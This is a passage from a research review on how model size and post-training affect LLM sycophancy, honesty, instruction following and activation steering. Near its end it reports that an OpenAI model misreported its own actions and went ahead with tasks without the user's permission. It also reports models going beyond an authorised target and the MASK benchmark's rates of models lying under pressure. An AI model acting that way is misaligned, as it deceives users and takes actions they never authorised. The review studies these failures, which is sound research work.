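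The other five manipulations were controls that added social context without endorsing an answer. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. In the fifth, the prompt mentioned a reward but not which answer would earn it. All five had flip rates below 1%, so claiming to be a professor had little effect when the user didn't endorse an answer.

### When instruction tuning helps

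De Marez and colleagues compared models by each one's flip rate under the manipulation that worked best against it. A regression on size, stage of training and family explained about 59% of the variation in these worst-case rates (on a logit scale). Size, including the way its effect depends on instruction tuning, accounted for about 63% of the explained part, or a little over a third of all the variation. This was more than any other factor in the regression.

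Instruction tuning lowered the worst-case flip rate in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth is Qwen3-14B. Below 7 billion parameters, tuning lowered the rate by a median of 9 percentage points where it helped and raised it by a median of 42 points where it hurt. Someone choosing a small open model therefore can't assume that the instruction-tuned version will be harder to mislead.

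De Marez and colleagues split the 23 pairs in half at their median size, 7 billion parameters, so that mark is not an estimate of where tuning starts to work. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 are the only families in which tuning switches once from harmful to helpful as size increases. In the other four families, the effect goes back and forth.

On items that both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model answered correctly under the neutral prompt, instruction tuning reduced the share of answers that flipped under pressure from 23.3% to 16.3%. The reduction was 9.1 percentage points when a user stated a belief and 6.3 points when experts, majorities or random people endorsed an answer. It was only 0.7 points for bribery, because tuned models kept 327 correct answers that their base versions abandoned but abandoned 301 that the base versions kept. A benchmark that used only bribes would have shown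 almost no benefit from instruction tuning.

The protection came from larger truth margins, which grew by a median of 10.75 logits. Like the larger model in the Canberra example, tuned models shifted further under pressure, by 2.67 logits, but usually started with a larger margin.

### What changes with size

For the effect of size, De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in each family, separately for base and tuned versions:

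| From smallest to largest model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in truth margin | +2.88 logits | +7.68 logits |
| Median change from sensitivity | −0.85 (more sensitive) | +1.44 (less sensitive) |
| Median change in margin under pressure | +2.19 logits | +9.55 logits |
| Items on which the larger model has the higher margin under pressure | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Flip rate as size increases | No clear trend | Falls |

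(The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians.)

Larger instruction-tuned models do better on every measure, and their flip rate falls with size on items with both small and large margins. Among base models, larger models usually favour the truth more strongly under pressure, but flip rates show no clear trend with size.

This is partly because a flip rate counts only whether the margin crosses zero. If the margin under pressure rises from 3 logits in a small model to 9 in a large one, the flip rate doesn't change, because neither model flips. It also doesn't change if the margin rises from −6 to −2, because both models flip. Larger models are also more sensitive to pressure, which cancels some of the gain from their larger margins. The larger base models held 716 answers that the smaller ones lost, but lost 129 that the smaller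 ones held.

The choice of items may also hide an improvement with size. Each model faced pressure only on items where it already favoured the truth. Larger models will tend to be tested on harder items that smaller models get wrong, and their preference for the truth on those items may be slight. The comparison of 716 with 129 uses the same items for both models, but the trend in flip rates is based on different items for different models.

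### Larger logits without more resistance

Some models produce more extreme probabilities than others. If training multiplied every margin in the small model by four, its margin in the Canberra example would rise from 2 to 8, but its shift would also rise from 3 to 12. The margin would end at −4 instead of −1, and the model would still flip. A larger margin in logits therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant to pressure.

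When De Marez and colleagues compared base and tuned models, they divided each model's results by the standard deviation of its own margins, because the margins of tuned models varied 3.9 times as much from item to item. The gain in margin from instruction tuning was 10.75 logits before this adjustment and 1.10 standard deviations after it, which is still substantial. The difference in sensitivity became 0.15 standard deviations in favour of the tuned models, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.49 once they allowed for the choice of models. So instruction tuning seems to increase the margin, but there is no clear evidence that it makes models harder to move relative to that margin.

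The table compares sizes in raw logits, which can be misleading for base models. If a larger base model simply scaled up a smaller one's logits, its margins and shifts would be larger but its flip rate would be the same. De Marez and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Scaling would raise the margin under pressure on every item that the smaller model held and lower it on every item that it lost. Base models held about 77% of items in the comparison with tuned models, so scaling alone could produce a figure not far below 81%. But scaling never changes an answer, so it can't explain why 716 answers were gained and only 129 lost. Larger base models are probably somewhat more robust, but the 81% exaggerates how much.

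The evidence that larger models resist pressure more is stronger for instruction-tuned models. Among these, the larger models' logits shifted less, whereas stretching would have made them shift more. Stretching also can't explain why flip rates fell.

### How far the results generalise

The comparison of base and tuned models has 28,704 paired observations from only 87 distinct questions. Each question appears with several false answers, eight kinds of pressure and up to 23 pairs of models. Treating the observations as independent would make the results look far too certain, so De Marez and colleagues recalculated them by repeatedly resampling the questions. This gave a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the 7-point drop in flip rate.

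That interval covers how the result might vary with other questions, not with other models. With the 23 pairs of models as the sample instead, the average benefit was no longer reliable, because tuning helped some sizes and hurt others. Of the separate effects on flip rates, only the protection against a user's stated belief remained reliable. The comparisons across size use even fewer independent cases, since six families provide at most six smallest-to-largest pairs of each kind.

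Qwen3-14B has twice as many parameters as the 7-billion cutoff, yet its tuned version was less robust than its base version. De Marez and colleagues treat this as an anomaly, but with so few large models it is hard to say how unusual it is. Developers also sometimes train models in the same family differently, for example by using distillation only for the small ones, so even these pairs do not isolate the effect of parameter count.

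*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found a similar result for instruction-tuned models on a larger set of questions. It tested 14 of these models on 42,608 questions with short factual answers, which the models wrote out instead of choosing from two options. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, with little change beyond that. But larger models were no better at correcting their own wrong answers when the user suggested a different wrong one.

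Seo and colleagues conclude that authority and social pressure matter little, but they tested this with users who claimed expertise themselves or warned that they would evaluate the response. The conclusion therefore doesn't contradict the 55% flip rate for experts. When the prompt attributed the false answer to an outside expert, accuracy fell by 16 points, the second-largest drop of 21 wordings. The largest, 29 points, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", though they caution that this wording may turn the question into a request to continue a scenario.

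Smaller studies find a weaker relationship. In an exploratory analysis, *SyPS* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least sensitive to social cues, but that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested whether playing an agreeable character makes a model more sycophantic, and found no clear relation with size among 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Both results are plausible if size explains only about a third of the differences between models.

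### Accuracy and honesty in MASK

A model that flips under pressure may have changed its assessment of the facts or only its answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to distinguish these cases. Each of their 1,500 examples pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false with neutral questions about the same fact. They asked for the fact three times without pressure and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Accuracy measures whether that belief is true. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts the belief, and the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie.

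Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with scale (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Scale here means training compute, not parameter count. The models come from five developers, so differences in training could account for much of the pattern. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design choices and fine-tuning. Among the models with individually listed rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%.

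The honesty score is also biased against models with more knowledge. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, it has no belief to contradict, so the example cannot count as a lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 60% of examples and lies in half of those. It lies in 30% of all examples and scores 70% for honesty. If a large model has a consistent belief in 90% of examples and lies in 45% of those, it lies in about 40% of all examples and scores about 60%, even though it is slightly less likely to contradict a belief. This could explain part of the negative correlation. Comparing lie rates only among examples with a consistent belief would be fairer across sizes.

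MASK also differs in that its prompts give a model a reason to say something false whatever it believes, whereas a user who says that an expert favours Sydney gives it a bad reason to believe something false. Some MASK prompts are outright requests for disinformation. A larger truth margin might protect a model against the bad reason but not against a request to deceive. The closest manipulation in the study by De Marez and colleagues is the bribe. Instruction tuning hardly lowered the flip rate under the bribe, even though it added almost 11 logits of margin.

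## What else changes when models get larger

Developers rarely train the small and large models of a family in the same way. They usually spend the most effort on the largest models and use cheaper methods for the rest. When two sizes were trained differently, a difference in steerability could come from either the size or the training.

### How the sizes in one family differ

Alibaba's Qwen3 model family appears in many studies of steerability. It has six standard models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all of them learned to predict text from the same collection of about 36 trillion tokens, but their later training differed.

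The 32-billion-parameter model and the 235-billion-parameter flagship went through four stages of post-training. The first trained them on examples of long reasoning, and the second used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The third added a mode without reasoning. The fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and formats.

The other six models, including all those from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained by distillation from larger ones. Each model first trained on responses from a larger "teacher". It then generated its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. The Qwen team compared this second step with reinforcement learning in the 8-billion-parameter model, on math and code problems. Distillation gave better results and took 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920, so the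 team had a good reason to train the sizes differently.

Post-training had a large effect on instruction following. With reasoning switched on, the 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 73.0% after the second stage of post-training to 78.4% after the third and 85.0% after the fourth, a gain of 12 points with no change in size. The finished 4-billion-parameter model scored only 3 points below the finished 32-billion-parameter model.

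The team also tested the previous generation, Qwen2.5, on IFEval. These are strict scores per prompt:

| Parameters (Qwen2.5 / Qwen3) | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3, reasoning off | Qwen3, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B / 1.7B | 42.5% | 68.2% | 72.5% |
| 3B / 4B | 58.2% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 7B / 8B | 71.2% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| 14B / 14B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| 32B / 32B | 79.5% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 72B / 235B | 84.1% | 83.2% | 83.4% |

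Qwen2.5 improved by 8.3 points from 7 to 32 billion parameters, about three times the standard error. Qwen3, the next generation from the same developer, hardly changed on the same benchmark from 8 to 32 billion parameters in either mode. A ceiling effect is not the main reason for the difference, because an improvement of half a logit would still have added more than 5 points to a score of 85%.

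Distillation may partly explain the narrowing. A small model that learns to match a larger one's outputs should end up closer to it than if the two had been trained separately, and Qwen3-14B scored about as well as its teachers. But Qwen also doubled the training text between the generations and revised the rest of the post-training, so the narrowing has several possible causes.

In other families, the models already differ in the first stage of training. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion one on 4 trillion, the 12-billion one on 12 trillion and the 27-billion one on 14 trillion. The largest has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but, by the formula $C \approx 6ND$, used about 190 times as much compute. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, the larger one had also been trained on 3.5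 times as many tokens.

Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models partly by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the trained network. It then trained the pruned models further, using the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as targets. A study that compares Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B is therefore comparing a compressed model with the original.

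Even when models of every size are trained on the same text, the smaller ones get more of it per parameter. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-32B on about 1,100. Researchers can hold either the amount of text or the ratio of text to parameters constant across sizes, but not both.

The Pythia models come much closer to a controlled comparison. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them on the same public text in the same order, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They are all base models, so researchers can use them to study activation steering but not whether size helps an assistant keep to its system prompt.

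OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes instruction-tuned models and versions from each stage of training, so researchers can find the stage at which a difference between sizes appears. But the sizes also differ in how much text they were trained on, with about 4 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Two families on MathIF

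*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a benchmark that combines mathematics problems with constraints on the reply. One model family improves steadily with size and another does not, so MathIF is useful for checking how much differences in training could explain.

MathIF has 420 prompts, with problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Each prompt has one, two or three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas, staying under 500 words or ending with an exact phrase. A reply passes if it satisfies every constraint, even if the solution is wrong.

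| Parameters (Qwen3 / DeepSeek-R1 distilled) | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B / – | 27.9% | – |
| 1.7B / 1.5B | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 4B / – | 44.1% | – |
| 8B / 7B | 37.9% | 26.4% |
| 14B / 14B | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| 32B / 32B | 43.8% | 42.6% |

Qwen3-14B had the highest score of all 23 models, 6.9 points above Qwen3-32B. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of that gap is

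$$\sqrt{\frac{0.507 \times 0.493}{420} + \frac{0.438 \times 0.562}{420}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points. The gap is twice its error, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 13.6 points. For a pair chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. But this pair attracts attention because the result is surprising, and the family has five pairs of neighbouring sizes. If size made no difference at all, the chance of finding such a gap in at least one of the five would be roughly 20%.

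The formula probably underestimates the uncertainty in the scores, because the 420 prompts share only 60 different constraints and combinations of constraints. Another set of constraints could change the scores by more than the formula allows for.

These scores make it unlikely that Qwen3-32B is much better than Qwen3-14B at this task, but they are only weak evidence that it is worse. Dong and colleagues also found the 14-billion-parameter model ahead on IFEval++, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the larger model really is worse. Even if it is, size might not be the cause, because the Qwen team also changed the training method between these two sizes, using distillation up to 14 billion parameters and full post-training at 32 billion.

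That cannot explain the other drop, from 4 to 8 billion parameters, because both of those models learned by distillation. The gap is 6.2 points, or 1.8 times its standard error. The share of correct solutions suggests another explanation for both drops:

| Qwen3 | All constraints satisfied | Correct solutions, no constraints given | Correct solutions, constraints given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 44.1% | 68.1% | 58.6% |
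| 8B | 37.9% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| 14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| 32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

The two models that followed constraints better lost more accuracy when they had to follow them. Accuracy fell by 9.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points in the 14-billion one, but only about 3 points in each of the 8- and 32-billion ones, which may have put more weight on the mathematics and less on the constraints. A score that counted only replies that were correct and followed the constraints might therefore rise more smoothly with size.

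### The steady series

The DeepSeek models differ in more than size. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a large reasoning model, R1, and made these smaller ones by further training existing Qwen2.5 models, all on the same 800,000 examples. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models began as Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, while the 14- and 32-billion ones began as the general Qwen2.5. The initial learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, also fell with size, from $1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$.

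The largest rise on MathIF, 12.9 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters, is less informative than the others because the starting model also changes there. Where the kind of starting model stays the same, the score rises by 9.3 points from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, more than three times the standard error of the rise, but by only 3.3 points from 14 to 32 billion, about one standard error. The series therefore supports an advantage of 7 billion parameters over 1.5 billion, but shows little about what happens above 14 billion.

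Experiments by Fu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the starting model matters. Before any reasoning training, the general Qwen2.5 7B passed 16.0% of MathIF prompts and Qwen2.5-Math 7B passed 9.8%. After both trained on the same 18,000 examples of mathematical reasoning, they passed 7.9% and 8.1%. The gap closed because the general model got worse. Because the two models scored so similarly after training, the starting model may not explain much of DeepSeek's 12.9-point rise, though the DeepSeek models trained on far more examples and scored much higher.

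DeepSeek also trained two Llama models on the 800,000 examples. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.1% on MathIF and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.4%. However, the smaller one started as a base model and the larger one as an instruction-tuned model, which had already learned to follow instructions.

Models of the same size can differ more than models of different sizes. The six models with 32 billion parameters in MathIF score between 15.5% and 43.8%. That 28-point range is wider than the 23-point range across all six sizes of Qwen3. Fu and colleagues mention Open-Reasoner-Zero and Qwen2.5-Math as families in which larger models do better, but the gains are 1.9 and 1.4 points, both smaller than their standard errors.

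### Effects of reasoning training

The title *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* might suggest that larger models are harder to control. It refers to training models to reason more, and the training experiments in the paper hold size constant. Fu and colleagues took four base models and trained each in several ways. One was to learn from 18,000 correct solutions, with long reasoning, that the reasoning model QwQ-32B had written. Another added reinforcement learning afterwards, with a reward for correct answers, and a third used reinforcement learning alone. The table shows how many of the 420 MathIF prompts each version passed:

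| Starting model | Before | Solutions only | Solutions, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 |

All twelve trained versions did worse than the models they came from, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the only clear losses were in versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Versions of the other models lost only 2 to 9 prompts, and the standard error of such a difference is about 8. Those models passed only about a tenth of the prompts before training, so a floor effect may hide part of the harm. Qwen2.5 7B passed 61 prompts and lost very little when reinforcement learning also rewarded the expected format for reasoning.

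The same experiment shows that training can remove an effect of size even when models of every size get the same training. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B passed 25 more prompts than Qwen2.5 1.5B, a gap of 6 percentage points and 2.6 times its standard error. After training on the same solutions, each passed 33. A study that tested only the trained models would have found no effect of size.

Fu and colleagues also found that models broke more constraints when their reasoning was longer. In one experiment, they trained the smallest DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it passed 19.0% of MathIF prompts and averaged 28.7% on mathematics tests. With a limit of about 8,000, it passed 14.3% and averaged 39.8%.

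One study suggests that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. Repeating the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised the share of prompts it passed by 15.5 points, from 43.8% to 59.3%, which is more than twice the gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The model could therefore satisfy many of the constraints it normally broke, although its correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

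*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is often relevant to the same debate, but it mainly tested a prompt asking models to reason step by step before answering, rather than a kind of training. IFEval scores fell for 12 of the 13 models in its results table, and every model did worse on ComplexBench, a benchmark with instructions that depend on one another. The largest fall on IFEval was in Llama 3 8B, from 75.2% to 59.0%. The losses had no clear relation to model size. Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters all lost about 8 points.

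Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 examples to find out what went wrong. Reasoning often helped models meet requirements for structure, such as valid JSON, and for unusual wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and broke a word limit, or added a helpful explanation to a reply that was supposed to contain only a quotation.

Li and colleagues also compared two pairs of models with and without built-in reasoning. On IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower with its thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training. Neither difference is much more than its standard error, and they acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled.

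Reasoning helps several models that were trained both to reason and to follow instructions. All eight Qwen3 models scored higher on IFEval with reasoning on, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. More recently, Xu and colleagues found a 15-point gain for Qwen3.5 27B on ComplexIF. But on the Qwen team's own test of writing to a requested length, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 87.3 to 73.5.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Switching reasoning on in a finished model shows whether writing out the reasoning improves the reply. Training a base model only on mathematics shows whether it gets worse at other tasks, which a developer can make up for later. Qwen3-32B, for example, gained 12 points on IFEval in the two stages that followed its reinforcement learning on reasoning. When comparing model sizes, both the amount of reasoning training and whether reasoning is on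 matter, and developers may choose both differently for small and large models.

### Instruction tuning and steering by examples

Post-training can also make a model easier to steer in one way and harder in another. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) measures in-context steerability, roughly how well a model adapts its answers to examples and other information in the prompt. For example, a user might show a model several of one person's film ratings and ask it to predict the next. The paper reports that current instruction-tuned models have difficulty with in-context steering, and treats base models as a very strong baseline.

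The proposed remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, is post-training on a collection of such tasks. It mostly preserved an ability that the base models already had. The test tasks came from different data sources than the training tasks. In multiple-choice accuracy, the tuned models matched the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat them in 3 and did worse in 2. On tasks with free-text answers, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons and beat them in 4.

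Ordinary instruction tuning also worsened calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were less well calibrated than their base models in all 10 comparisons.

If a developer gives its largest models the most instruction tuning, the tuning might make them look more steerable on a test that uses stated instructions and less steerable on a test that uses examples. Researchers couldn't tell from either result how model size itself affects steerability.

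### Why closed frontier models cannot settle the question

Companies usually don't publish the sizes of their strongest models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* leaves the parameter counts blank for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its comparison tables. Without those numbers, nobody outside the companies can relate these models' behaviour to their size.

Comparing two recent OpenAI models could wrongly suggest that larger models are easier to control, if someone assumed that the newer one was larger. One OpenAI test measured whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the flagship model in September 2026, credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment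 together.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes misreported its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The Wall Street Journal's article, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, describes the model as better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily.

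This regression doesn't show that larger models are harder to control, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either version, and GPT-6.1 may be no larger than GPT-6. The regression could come entirely from training that rewarded persistence. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company claims that documents produced by the new model follow the user's directions more closely. Steerability therefore seems to have fallen and then risen across three versions in under three months, and neither change can be attributed to size.

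### What a controlled test would require

A controlled test would start with base models of at least four sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, as the Pythia models were. With only two sizes, researchers cannot tell a steady improvement from one that levels off or reverses. Every model would get the same post-training stages, examples and rewards. No model would be distilled from a larger one in its family, because that could make their scores more similar.

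The same recipe can use different settings for models of different sizes. The best learning rate often depends on the size of a network, so using one rate for all sizes could disadvantage some of them. The Qwen team set the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. A fair test would tune these settings equally carefully for every size, using prompts that are not in the final test.

Researchers would need to test the model from each stage of training, with and without reasoning, to see whether an effect of size is already present in the base models or appears only after a particular stage. The benchmark should be neither too easy nor too hard for any model size, and it should score the quality of the reply as well as whether the reply meets the constraints.

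Each size would also need several training runs. Two runs with the same recipe can produce different models because of random choices, such as the order of the examples. All the standard errors for MathIF above cover only the choice of prompts. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and researchers train each size $r$ times and test it on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the gap between two sizes is about

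$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{r} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

where $p$ is the typical score. Suppose that $p$ is 50% and $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points. With one run per size and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 4.8 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 4.3, whereas five runs per size would reduce it to 2.9 with the original 1,000 prompts.

More runs would not show whether the result holds in other model families, which are trained on different text and have different network designs. Three families would all agree on direction by chance 25% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. A test based on direction alone therefore needs at least six families to meet the usual 5% standard, or nine in total if one disagrees with the others.

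Six families with four sizes each and three runs per size would require 72 rounds of post-training, or 144 if researchers also compared versions with and without reasoning training. They could save money by using one base model for each size and repeating only the post-training, though this would miss random variation from pretraining. Fu and colleagues already did part of this by training two sizes on the same examples. A stronger experiment would add more sizes and families, repeat each run, and use models that pass far more than a tenth of the prompts before reasoning training.

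## Activation steering across sizes within one model family

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations directly, so the result does not depend on how well the model follows instructions. Studies of three model families disagree about whether it works better in larger models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers set the strength of the intervention and measured its effect.

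### How activation steering works

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of prompts. To make a model bring up Paris, we could compare sentences about the city, such as "We flew into Paris in spring", with neutral ones. The vector has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

We then give the model a prompt that has nothing to do with Paris and, at the chosen layer, replace the activations $h$ with

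$$h' = h + \lambda d$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. The later layers then process $h'$ as they would any other activations. A positive strength steers the model toward the concept and a negative one steers it away. We repeat the addition for every token the model writes.

Finally, we compare the model's output with and without the vector on the same prompt. More mentions of Paris would not be enough to show that the vector represents Paris, because any large disturbance could make unusual words more likely. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* therefore pairs each concept with a control, such as Tokyo. The Paris vector must favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither.

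The useful range of strengths can be narrow. In one example from the same paper, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B wrote a two-sentence story about a woman looking out at her garden. With a Paris vector 20% as long as the activations, she looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At 35%, the model just repeated "Parisian".

The choice of layer matters too. Billa tried to make two small models say "Paris" where the right answer was London. Adding a vector at layer 13 worked in OLMo-2-1B, which completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, steering did nothing at layer 13 but worked at layer 22. Layer 13 is about four fifths of the way through OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, but only halfway through Gemma-2-2B, which has 26.

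### Why the same strength is not the same dose

Activations also differ in length between models. Their length, written $\lVert h \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a small model's activations have length 50 and a large model's have length 200, a steering vector of length 10 is 20% as long as the small model's activations but only 5% as long as the large model's. The vector might barely change the large model's output, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the large model is harder to steer.

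One remedy is to set the strength as a share $c$ of the activations' length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Dividing $d$ by its own length keeps only its direction, so $c = 0.2$ means 20% of the activations' length in every model. Without this correction, the steering vectors in the Qwen3 models ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size. The same nominal strength therefore gave one model more than twice the relative dose of another. Even with the correction, two models may react differently to the same proportion.

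The dose also depends on how many layers the experimenter steers. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* compared steering one layer of OLMo-2-7B with steering all of them, using vectors scaled to length 1. The two methods worked about equally well at their best strengths, which were 9 for one layer and 0.7 for all layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so steering every layer at a fixed strength adds more vectors.

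The three studies handled these choices differently:

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Five, 160M to 6.9B | 7B and 32B | Five, 0.6B to 14B |
| Strength | Unscaled difference vector | Ten fixed values, 0.1 to 1.0 | Tuned share of activation length |
| Layers | Best single layer | All | Tuned single layer |
| Outcome | Probability of one word | Success, coherence and diversity of long replies | Probability of target words relative to control words |
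| Reported result | Better up to 2.8B, then flat | Usually better at 7B | No detectable trend |

### The shift in one word's probability

Billa's concepts are choices between two words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" for a country's continent. The experiment adds a vector for one answer to prompts that call for the other and measures how much the first answer's probability rises. In Pythia, the closest of the three families to a controlled comparison, the number of "steerable" concepts rose from 5 of 23 to 9 of 23, but this is not a count of concepts that were steered successfully.

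Billa counts a concept as steerable based on a method called the logit lens. It feeds the activations from an intermediate layer straight into the model's output step, which turns activations into word probabilities. If the correct word comes out on top for more than 10% of prompts at any layer, the concept counts as steerable. The measured effect of steering follows a different pattern:

| Pythia | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
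|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean accuracy of the logit lens | 5.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Mean rise in the target word's probability, in points | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Billa reports that the mean effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest. All of that growth came between 160 and 410 million parameters, and the 410-million-parameter model did as well as one 17 times its size. These results suggest that the smallest model is harder to steer, but they are little evidence on whether size helps beyond 410 million parameters.

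The logit lens predicts steering well in the two largest Pythia models, where its accuracy and the measured effect have a rank correlation of 0.86, but less well in the smallest, where the correlation is only 0.42. Its accuracy also depends partly on whether the model can answer the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens found the correct word for 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the type of question, and for at most 17% of those the model answered wrongly. A larger model that answers more prompts correctly would therefore appear to have more steerable concepts, even if steering vectors affected it no more strongly.

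Changes in probability, like benchmark scores, depend on the starting point. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 1% to 7%, or from 20% to 65%. If a larger model already gives the target word a higher probability, the same logit increase will make steering look several times stronger.

### Three trends from the same Qwen3 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows that the choice of method can change how steerability appears to vary with model size. The effect of steering rose steadily from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B when the study used an unscaled vector, a fixed layer and the probability of the target's first token as the outcome. Results were erratic and looked more like a decline when the study set the strength to 100% of the activations' length at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

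For the main analysis, the researchers tuned the layer and strength separately for each model. They tried three layers and five strengths on 24 concepts, including cities, people, animals and abstract ideas such as freedom. They used three quarters of the concepts to pick the best of the 15 combinations and measured its effect on the rest, then rotated the groups until they had tested every concept. This prevents a setting from scoring well just because it suited the concepts used to choose it.

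| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that passed all three checks, fixed setting | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts that passed all three checks, tuned setting | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Mean effect, tuned setting | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The last row shows how much the log-probability of the target's words rose relative to the control's. Steering worked at every size, but its effect was strongest in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and weakest in the 4-billion-parameter one. In every model, steering worked best at the layer about 80% of the way through. The paper describes its Qwen3 models as base models, so differences in post-training between the sizes should not affect the comparison.

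The steering effect rises by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. At the top of that interval, the effect would grow by about 3.3 from the smallest model to the largest, which is more than a quarter of the average effect. The study therefore cannot rule out a moderate benefit of size.

Even this interval is too narrow for conclusions about other models, because it accounts only for variation across concepts. Fitting a line to the five averages in the table, with the models as the sample, gives about the same slope but an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3. With so few points, and such uneven ones, the table provides very little evidence about the effect of size in general.

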